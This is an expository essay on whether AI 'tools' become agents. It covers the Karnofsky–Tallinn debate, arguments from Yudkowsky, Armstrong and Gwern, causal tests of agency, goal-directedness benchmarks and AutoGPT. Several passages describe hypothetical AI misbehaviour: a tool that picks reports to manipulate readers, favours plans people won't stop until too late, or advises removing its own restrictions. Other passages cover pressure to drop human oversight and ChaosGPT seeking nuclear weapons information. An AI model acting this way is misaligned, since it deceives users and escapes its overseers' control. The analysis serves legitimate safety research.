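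He later asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn Karnofsky's tool into a genie (Bostrom's term for a machine that carries out commands) or a sovereign (one that acts on an open-ended mandate) by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

The loop changes more than the last line. It replaces the user's request with a standing goal, sends each answer out instead of displaying it, and repeats. To respond to events, it would also need fresh data on every pass, whereas Karnofsky's data set D is fixed. Even so, the additions would take only a few lines of code if the connections to the world already existed.

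Karnofsky hesitated because a program that only sends packets might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. He knew the counterargument, that a cleverer machine would learn to overpower people just as people learned to kill elephants, and thought it was probably correct. His doubt was about how powerful the program would be, not whether it would be an agent. A loop that tried and failed to remove the world's oxygen would still be choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal, so on that question his answer is closer to "yes" than it sounds.

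Karnofsky and Tallinn were applying the word "tool" to different things. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function in the sketch worried him, Tallinn named the predictor. If the predictor stays the same, adding the loop, the goal and the internet connection is a small change by most measures. Karnofsky meant the whole program, including its display and the user's request. The loop removes both, so the result is a new program, and whether it is a tool or an agent is weak evidence about which the old one was.

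Tallinn's bearer doesn't make the tool an agent either. The predictor is much like the image classifier in the cup-fetching robot. It matches actions with outcomes both before and after someone adds the loop, and other code chooses the action. Tallinn could accept this, because his claim that the tool was unstable was about what would happen to it once people had it.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as three claims: that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects such as seizing resources or giving manipulative answers, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Based only on the number of claims, Tallinn put the chance that all three were true at less than 10 per cent, and after weighing other evidence, at probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky said the three claims weren't exactly his position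 but might be close enough.

Later critics of tool AI made two kinds of argument, often in the same essay, that support different conclusions. One is about whether the program has side effects, which depends largely on how it works inside. The other is about whether anyone uses it to build something else, which depends on people.

### Search inside the program

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He began with line 2, because no program can check every possible action. Even a route planner uses a shortcut, such as a search that explores the most promising roads first. On harder problems a program can at best find a good answer, and which one it finds depends on the search method as well as the goal.

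His example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about thirty years to establish that some positions need at least 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing a new algorithm, rather than using the planning method people are born with. A machine expected to improve on such work would have to do original research and write its own code. Karnofsky's sketch would have to fit all of this into a few short lines. Tallinn had similarly complained that the prediction function was "a rug" under which the sketch swept every problem.

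The objection shows that the sketch omits most of the difficult work, but it doesn't establish that the program is an agent, because a route planner with a very clever method still only compares routes.

Bostrom took the argument further in *Superintelligence*. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom worried that a capable tool contains planners that are themselves quite intelligent. While working out how to search, such a planner may find that a dangerous intermediate step would help, and take it. Here the suspected agent is one component of the tool, and the affordances that matter are processor time, memory and anything else the computer can reach.

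Tallinn had raised the same possibility. He asked what an oracle would do with a really hard question, such as the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP, and what would guarantee that its efforts had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied only that this sounded like a reasonable question for someone who feared their oracle was unsafe. Tallinn later wrote that it would be very hard to show that the prediction function had no side effects. Karnofsky answered that to compare actions, a computer must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do. He saw prediction as a formula applied to data, and computers already evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world.

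That is a good answer for the program he wrote, in which the data are fixed and nothing requests more hardware. It is less convincing for a program that controls how it uses its own computer, since some steps of the calculation would be actions with effects. Karnofsky considered one such case, a tool that needs more data. He proposed that the tool recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that it take on its own only a few simple, safe actions that its programmers had approved in advance. The same rule could cover requests for hardware, if the programmers can identify every such request.

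Bostrom also wrote that these dangerous plans "come into view" only when the software's cognitive abilities are high enough, so by his argument Google Maps remains a tool. Whether a far more capable successor would also be a tool depends on how it runs its search, which nobody can tell from its display.

### The report as an action

Yudkowsky's better argument concerned the reporting function in line 6. To explain a plan well, a program has to choose the output that will bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth, which means selecting an output for its effect on a person. A sufficiently sophisticated reporting function could therefore be an agent, even if all it can do is display information.

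In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Reply*, Karnofsky tried to show how a programmer could avoid this. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy but contain no procedure for carrying it out. It would print the policy and answer questions about the policy's effects by a fixed method that used no utility function.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's internal models of the world could take any form, so no fixed method could translate them into English. Choosing which effects of a plan to mention was just as hard, because listing them all would take forever. A plan to get his grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a program that didn't know the music mattered might not mention the loss.

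Karnofsky answered that a dump of Google Maps' calculations would mean nothing to him either, yet the route map explains the result well enough, and developers had repeatedly solved such problems. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too easy because Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. Even the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. The record of ordinary software supports Karnofsky's view, but mostly for tasks where the designers know in advance what a user needs to see. A driver wants the distance, the time and the turns, but there is no comparable short list for a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy.

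Stuart Armstrong's critique in *Tools versus agents* focuses on the reporting step. Even if a very capable program's plan would kill everyone, its instructions would be steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and e-mailing a politician, so readers would depend on the summary to learn where the plan led. Someone therefore has to specify what makes a summary good. If the rule is that people in the future will agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree will satisfy it. Armstrong concluded that the rule for summaries plays the role that the utility function plays in an agent, and is about as hard to get right. People also cannot choose the rule by comparing sample summaries, because they would not know what the samples were summaries of.

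He also imagined a plan to kill everybody one at a time, beginning with Abdul and Beatrice. An agent could start carrying it out itself, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first two deaths. A program that predicted this failure would rank the plan low. Its highest-ranked plans would be those that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. In that sense, the program would favour seductive plans without any desire to seduce anyone.

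This argument depends on an ambiguity in line 3, which a reader pointed out in the comments under *Objection 2*. The predictor could be estimating either of two things:

predict(people carry out a, D)

predict(the program displays a, D)

If the program scores each plan as if people had already carried it out, a murderous plan may score well, but it then appears on the screen and horrifies the reader. Karnofsky meant the tool to work this way. If the score instead depends on how readers react, the program is choosing what to display for its effect on them. That program already fits the definition of an agent without any extra access, so a test that looks only for what it would do with more affordances would miss this. An inspector who looked only for an executing step would call it a tool, because its last line still reads "report".

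Armstrong's remaining worry applies to both versions. Any plan can use a capable AI, so the best plans may involve building an agent or removing the tool's restrictions. A reader who followed such a plan would make the edit to line 6 on the program's advice.

### Why people might convert a tool

People have their own reasons to make that edit. Karnofsky suggested that his disagreements with Tallinn were less about computer science than about philosophy and guesses about how people would use a particular kind of AI.

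Gwern makes the fullest case that people would turn a tool AI into an agent. He argues that they want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about a route. Human approval also slows the system down. If a trading program takes one second to choose an order and its overseer takes another second to approve it, the pair can never work more than twice as fast as they do now, however fast the program becomes. If the program becomes ten times faster, each order takes 1.1 seconds, one of which is the overseer's. Removing the overseer would then make trading eleven times as fast. The incentive to turn a tool into an agent therefore grows as the tool improves.

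In some fields, human involvement eventually makes the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first the grandmasters chose most of the moves and checked them for blunders with the program. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

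Gwern adds that agents will also be better at thinking. A program that can choose which data to study and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. He supports this with a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and only give answers, so anything a tool can do, some agent can do too. If V measures performance, then:

best V among agents ≥ best V among tools

He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. However, the proof compares the best possible systems of each type, while buyers have to choose among existing systems that they have some reason to trust. An agent that declines to act is also not a tool by the counterfactual test, because it would act if acting helped.

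In another question, Tallinn suggested that competing groups would try to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that there would be strong pressure to do so, but doubted that it would lead groups to turn tools into agents. He argued that the first unscrupulous owner of such a tool could use its advice to take over the world, and would strongly resist letting it act freely. In the 2012 essay, he added that anyone who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security against such people.

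Holden Karnofsky's claim that software normally works like Google Maps is less secure. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the user for approval. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook those that act without asking.

All of these arguments are about the deployment. Even if Gwern is completely right, the package that displays a route today is still a tool. The arguments bear on how likely it is to be converted into an agent, which has little to do with the size of the edit. Connecting a route planner to a self-driving car takes years of engineering, but many people want the result, whereas nobody has a reason to write the few lines that would e-mail every route to a stranger. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, so a route planner and a program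 that recommends drug doses could have the same code in line 6 and very different chances of conversion.

He also observes that Google Maps affects the world without any conversion. Many drivers follow its directions, so the deployment changes a city's traffic, and routes that are each best for one driver can leave everyone slower. But if the software scores each route only for the driver who asked, it is not choosing routes for their effect on the city's traffic, so its large effects are not enough to make it an agent.

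### What a human reader adds

Karnofsky's strongest point was that a mistake in a tool first appears as a bad suggestion. If the program misunderstands a request, it ranks a wrong answer first, and a person can reject that answer, change the settings and try again. Armstrong accepted that even a list of terrible plans would help the programmers correct the program. He judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

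The benefit depends on whether the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. A driver can see that a route crosses a lake. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, where people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Some hard problems have solutions that are easy to check, and for others the operators could verify a random sample with more effort. Gwern warns that people also check less as their trust grows and lose the skill to check at all, like drivers who follow directions without looking at the road. The same software can therefore be much safer in an office where people can and do check its answers than in one where they don't.

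In Karnofsky's AIXI proposal, people examine each policy, carry out the acceptable ones by other means, and repeat this until they are confident that the program is reliable, at which point he thought "more automation may be called for". Similarly, he said that in data collection, programmers could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. He and Gwern both expected people to let AI systems take some actions themselves. Karnofsky wanted this to happen one domain at a time and only after testing, while Gwern expected competition to push people into it sooner.

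## The thermostat and the trained policy in a causal definition of agency

Karnofsky and his critics argued about whether a program would choose its output for its effect on the world, but they had no agreed experiment to settle the question. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed one. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation.

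By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that changes what a system's actions lead to but keeps the available actions the same, whereas the counterfactual test gives the system more access to the world.

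### The mouse and the cheese

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips into the opposite square. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways, by walking to the right and finding it there or by slipping to the left and finding it there:

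P(cheese, if it chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese, if it chooses left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore choose right. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two results swap. Choosing right now wins only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows about the change will switch to the left.

Kenton and colleagues describe this situation with two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* record what happens in one round: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism variables* describe the rules that connect those events. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, the location of the cheese is the mechanism for its reward, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. Picking up the mouse once and putting it in the left square changes an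 object-level variable. Moving the cheese for many rounds, so that the mouse can learn where it is, changes a mechanism. The mouse is an agent because its policy responds to changes in the other mechanisms.

The experimenter looks for such responses by changing one mechanism at a time and holding the others fixed. Because the policy might react to the cheese without being aimed at getting it, the experimenter also disconnects the choice from its effects, for example by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, moving the cheese should no longer change its policy. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter disconnects the cheese from the mouse's position. The mouse will then stop adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

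Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that no agent switches between equally good policies without a reason. Real animals and AI systems will often violate both assumptions, so an actual experiment would give weaker evidence than the proof implies.

Even so, the procedure can separate the two readings of the predictor in Karnofsky's sketch. Suppose a route planner scores each route assuming the driver takes it. It displays a different route when a road closes, but it would do so even if nobody were looking at the screen, so it isn't an agent. A planner that scores each display by where the driver ends up is an agent, because if it learned that a certain driver always turned the opposite way, it would display a left turn to make the driver go right.

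### Systems together with the process that made them

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the machine on when the room is cold, making it colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

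The causal definition applies in the same way to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a program adjusts its weights to increase its reward. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, most such systems will not change their policy when their actions start to have different effects. The trained policy is therefore generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Some trained policies are exceptions because they can adjust to new feedback while their weights stay the same.

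The training process lies outside the weights and the scaffold, and often outside the deployment as well. Including it extends the system back in time to the people and programs that shaped it. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But it is a poor way to classify finished products, because almost anything people design for a purpose counts as an agent once its designers are part of the system. Google Maps together with its programmers, for example, would count as an agent because the programmers would rewrite it if a country started driving on the other side of the road.

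The creation process matters more when it is still running. Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and other researchers had earlier proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. They argued that such a recommender would have no incentive to change its users' opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and the recommender's policy will change with it. By the paper's definition, the recommender is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram omits the mechanisms, so it looks the same whether or not this happens.

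### Different diagrams of the same system

Even when everyone agrees about how a system works, they can find different agents in it. One example is *actor-critic* learning, a form of reinforcement learning that divides the work between two components. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses an action using those predictions. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. If R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the two components have these objectives:

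actor: maximise Y

critic: maximise −(R − Y)²

A detailed diagram shows two agents, the actor and the critic, neither of which has the reward itself as its objective. The critic's objective is highest, at zero, when its prediction is exactly right. If actions start leading to different states, the critic adapts because its predictions would otherwise be wrong. If the critic's policy is held fixed, the actor doesn't adapt, because its objective depends only on the critic's prediction.

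A simpler diagram leaves out some variables and shows a single agent that acts on the environment to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate but reject a third, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings. A reader of that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward. People can therefore choose how much detail to include, but some choices produce an incorrect diagram.

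The chat model in the second program allows a similar choice. A detailed diagram might separate the weights, the control loop and the customer, while a simpler one might show a single system that handles the customer's e-mail. The procedure has particular trouble with parts that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot with the same objective, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error caused by breaking one of their assumptions. It could also treat a customer and a program working on the same request as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) examine when a group should count as one agent. They are concerned that several simple agents might accidentally form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every member.

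Leaving a variable out of a diagram can also change which part of a system seems to make the decision. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the diagram contains all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the objective. Omitting the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. Omitting the correctness of the readings instead leaves the blueprint as the decision and makes the thermometer the objective.

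They find none of these descriptions unreasonable, and conclude that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model. But nobody thinks a thermometer decides anything. In the diagram without the blueprint, "decision" marks a choice that somebody made about the thermometer. A diagram that includes a chat model's replies but leaves out its training could likewise attribute the developers' choices to the chat model.

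### The prompt as input or mechanism

*Discovering Agents* does not discuss language models, so applying its definition to one takes some interpretation. Suppose someone describes the mouse's situation to the chat model, whose weights are frozen, and asks it to reply "left" or "right". Other software then moves the mouse accordingly. When the prompt puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.9, the model replies "right". When the prompt gives the probability as 0.1, the model replies "left". Whether its policy has changed depends on how we classify the prompt:

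π(reply | prompt, message)

π_prompt(reply | message)

In the first line, the prompt is an object-level input, and the policy π is the rule that maps every possible input to a reply. The weights fix that rule, so a new prompt changes the reply but not the policy, much as a colder room makes a thermostat turn on the heater without changing its rule. The chat model is then no more an agent than a frozen policy from reinforcement learning.

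Both lines describe the same calculation with the same weights, but in the second the prompt is part of the mechanism. The policy is the rule that connects messages to replies under a particular prompt, so a different prompt produces a different policy. On this description, the model has adapted to a change in the consequences of its replies and passes the test.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object more generally that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their own version of the mouse example, the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when the diagram includes them.

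Two parts of *Discovering Agents* support treating the prompt as a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people would usually adapt if suitably informed, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. It would be odd to count a note that tells a person where the cheese is but not a prompt that tells a model the same thing. They also discuss a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its choice in the second round depends on what happened in the first. They treat the first round as part of the mechanism and so classify the program as an agent, even though its code can stay the same throughout. For a language model, a prompt that accumulates the results of earlier actions could serve the same function as the bandit's history.

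Unlike the bandit algorithm, the weights do not automatically receive the results of each round. A visitor has to tell the website's chat model that the cheese has moved, or the model will go on replying "right". The adaptation therefore depends on both the model and whatever keeps the prompt accurate. In the second program, the control loop keeps the prompt accurate by feeding back the results of each action, so the scaffolded system may qualify as an agent without a visitor's help, which the website's system needs.

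A reasonable convention is to count text as part of the mechanism if it stays in place across a series of replies, such as a standing instruction or a record of past results, and to count the latest message as an input. Anyone who applies the definition to a language model should state such a convention, because the fact that the weights are frozen doesn't settle the question.

One changed prompt is also not enough to show that the model is responding to consequences and not just to words, because a model that named the side with the cheese would have given the same two replies. A better prompt would also change the ice, so that the mouse goes where it intends with probability only 0.25. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, choosing right then wins 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70 of the time. A model that selects its reply based on the consequences should answer "right", even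 though the cheese is probably on the left.

### Agents and devices

A different approach is to classify a system only by what it has been observed to do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One describes the system as a *device* that follows rules connecting inputs to outputs, and the other describes it as an agent that pursues a goal. They give each explanation a starting probability of one half and update it with Bayes' rule:

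P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach.

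By this standard, the thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heater when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, is easier to classify. Its policy network can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of weights, whereas the goal of winning at go is simple to state. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that there may be strong reason to describe a system as an agent even if it is entirely reactive.

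A frozen network like AlphaGo's would generally fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, because it would presumably go on playing ordinary go if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues disagree with Kenton and colleagues because they want the explanation that best fits the network's behaviour, while Kenton and colleagues want to know whether that behaviour would change if it stopped achieving the goal. The second question is more useful for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances, but answering it requires experiments, not just records of past behaviour.

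Kenton and colleagues also object that a method based only on observed behaviour may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since its position happens to be optimal. They add that the method works poorly when a system has very few possible behaviours, because describing a single choice between two options in terms of a goal is no simpler than describing the choice directly.

The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation scored 64.5 (lower is a better fit), and the explanation with a single fixed goal scored 92.1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals, the agent explanation scored 30.3 for the same path. They also assume that the observer already knows which system is under study, so the observer cannot use the method to choose between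 the weights, the scaffolded system and the deployment.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Later researchers have mostly measured degrees of goal-directedness instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues score how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

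Their experiments used simulated policies in a small grid with a cliff, not language models. A policy that made 10 per cent of its moves at random scored 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue, and at 50 per cent it scored 0.20. For language models, they warned against using a model's own text as the goal, because any policy that always responds in the same way to the same input can look perfectly directed at producing its own output. For a system that follows instructions, they recommended including the instruction among the variables on which the goal depends. A prompt can then help define the goal, as well as being an input or part of the mechanism.

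*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is close to the best one for many possible reward functions, particularly those that give rewards in only a few situations. Xu and Rivera tested it in toy environments and explored how it might extend to large language models.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models directly. They wanted to separate what a model can do from how far it uses its abilities, so they compared its score with the score it could have achieved:

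GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random choices, and R* is an estimate of the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. If random choices produced towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would produce 18, and the model actually built towers of 17, its goal-directedness would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

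The tasks involved virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block, but with random errors, and the instructions explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. To calculate R*, the researchers first had the model estimate the height of one block as its only task. They then simulated the towers that a builder with the same accuracy would choose. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two groups and build towers of nearly equal height from them. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20 per cent chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

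Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block task but did not bring it close to using its full abilities. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

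The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is intrinsic to a model, which would make it a property of the weights. This evidence is limited because all the tasks used the same blocks and a similar interaction format. The researchers also describe the models as non-scaffolded, but software passed each action to the virtual environment, returned the result and asked for another action, which makes it a scaffold in the broad sense. Because this scaffold was nearly the same for every model, the stable ranking could reflect a property of the weights alone or of the weights in that particular loop.

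The scores also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model might take few measurements because its developers trained it to finish quickly, so a low score could reflect a competing goal. The models tested are now well behind the best available, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. Controlled changes to the agent's environment did not disrupt its behaviour when the task stayed equally difficult. The agent also coped with instrumental goals, which matter only as steps towards something else. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Its response to these cues suggests that it was partly reacting to appearances rather than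 choosing actions only for their effects.

The same researchers used *activation probes*, which are meant to extract particular information from a network's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned. Probes measure the model's own activity, so they avoid some of the uncertainty about what the surrounding software contributes. However, that activity depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so a probe may detect a goal that the prompt has just supplied. Researchers would need to vary the prompt before attributing the goal to the weights.

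## AutoGPT: a language model placed in a loop

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published a free program called AutoGPT. The user gives the program a goal in ordinary language, and the program calls GPT-4 repeatedly, asking for the next step each time and carrying it out. Tallinn had asked Karnofsky about adding a main loop like this twelve years earlier, and now anyone who paid for access to GPT-4 could try one. AutoGPT soon became the top trending project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People used it to research headphones, write software and outline podcasts. Somebody set up a version called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about people on Twitter.

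### One cycle of the program

The user gives AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals. Suppose the goal is to compare headphones and save the comparison in a file. The program puts this goal into a prompt along with standard text. The version of the prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists four resources: internet access, long-term memory, file output and helper agents that run on the weaker model GPT-3.5. It also has rules about performance, including a reminder that every command has a cost.

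The prompt also specifies the format of the reply, which *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces. The reply has a "thoughts" part, with fields for the main thought, the reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and a summary for the user, and a "command" part, with a name and arguments. In the headphones example, GPT-4 might write under "thoughts" that it needs recent reviews, that the plan is to search, read and write, and that it should not rely on one website. Under "command", it might write a search for "best headphones". GPT-4 only writes this text. AutoGPT's code then extracts the command and runs the search.

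The thoughts and the search results then go into memory, and the program builds the next prompt from them. With M for the model and E for the environment, cycle t looks roughly like this:

(thoughts_t, command_t) = M(goals, memory_t)

result_t = E(command_t)

memory_{t+1} = memory_t + thoughts_t + command_t + result_t

The prompt has room for only part of the memory. On the second cycle, GPT-4 receives a list of reviews and may choose to open one. Its weights don't change and it retains nothing between calls, so AutoGPT stores the memory outside the model. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a bare GPT model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

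Unlike Karnofsky's sketch, AutoGPT has no code that predicts and scores the outcomes of actions. Any comparison of actions happens inside GPT-4's computation or in the text it writes. The loop adds persistence, memory and the means to act.

### How well it worked

AutoGPT often repeated the same subtask endlessly. It was also expensive because every step needed a paid call to GPT-4. *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, provides some early measurements. A typical easy question asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website. The harder levels need more steps and more kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

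| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 scores about 4.2 per cent alone and about 4.7 per cent inside AutoGPT, weighted by the number of questions. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes to answer an easy question, while GPT-4 alone took about 11 seconds. The benchmark's creators suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly responsible for these results.

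Errors also compound over long chains of steps. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a person in a chat can ignore a wrong answer, while an unattended program builds on it. They imagine a system that makes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy but still puts eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of success, a 50-step job has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50).

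Scores were much higher two years later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a single general-purpose scaffold scored 49.7 per cent on 165 GAIA questions with the model GPT-4.1 and 64.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4. The 2023 table used a different set of questions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Newer models have since scored higher than both.

Part of what made AutoGPT's scaffold distinctive has since moved into the weights. AutoGPT had to prompt the model for reasoning, a plan and criticism, then extract a command from the reply. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models through training. Hugging Face notes that modern interfaces deliver a model's tool call as a separate object, which the harness can pass directly to the right function.

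### What became an agent

The project's own description doesn't settle whether the agent is the program or the model. *Auto-GPT*, the GitHub page by Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, first describes "this program, driven by GPT-4" as pursuing the user's goal. The next sentence presents AutoGPT as an early example of "GPT-4 running fully autonomously", as if the model were the agent and the program only the environment it runs in.

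Many writers hold that the scaffold turns a model into an agent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, define agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to do so. They do not count existing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products, as agents, but they say that scaffolding can make such a model "more agentic" and give AutoGPT as their example.

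This is partly true by definition. Their account has four dimensions, and a loop with internet access clearly raises two of them, a system's direct impact on the world and its ability to achieve goals over a long period. It also raises a third, because people have less to specify. Whether it raises the fourth, goal-directedness, is much less clear, because AutoGPT's loop would also carry out the commands of a model that chose them at random.

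Hugging Face's glossary says of a model, "Wrap it in scaffolding and a harness and it becomes an agent." It also repeats a popular equation, Agent = Model + Harness. These claims differ, because in the first the model itself becomes the agent, while in the equation the agent is a new thing that has the model as a part. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on a usage similar to the equation, in which an LLM (large language model) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools here are functions such as web search. Willison, who had earlier gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter, does not require that a user set the goal, since some products have one model set goals for another. AutoGPT meets this definition even when it fails to achieve its goal.

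The opposing view is that the weights already have the disposition to act as an agent, and the loop triggers it, just as a match is flammable before anyone strikes it. On this view, GPT-4 was an agent, or close to one, before Richards wrote any code, and AutoGPT made that visible.

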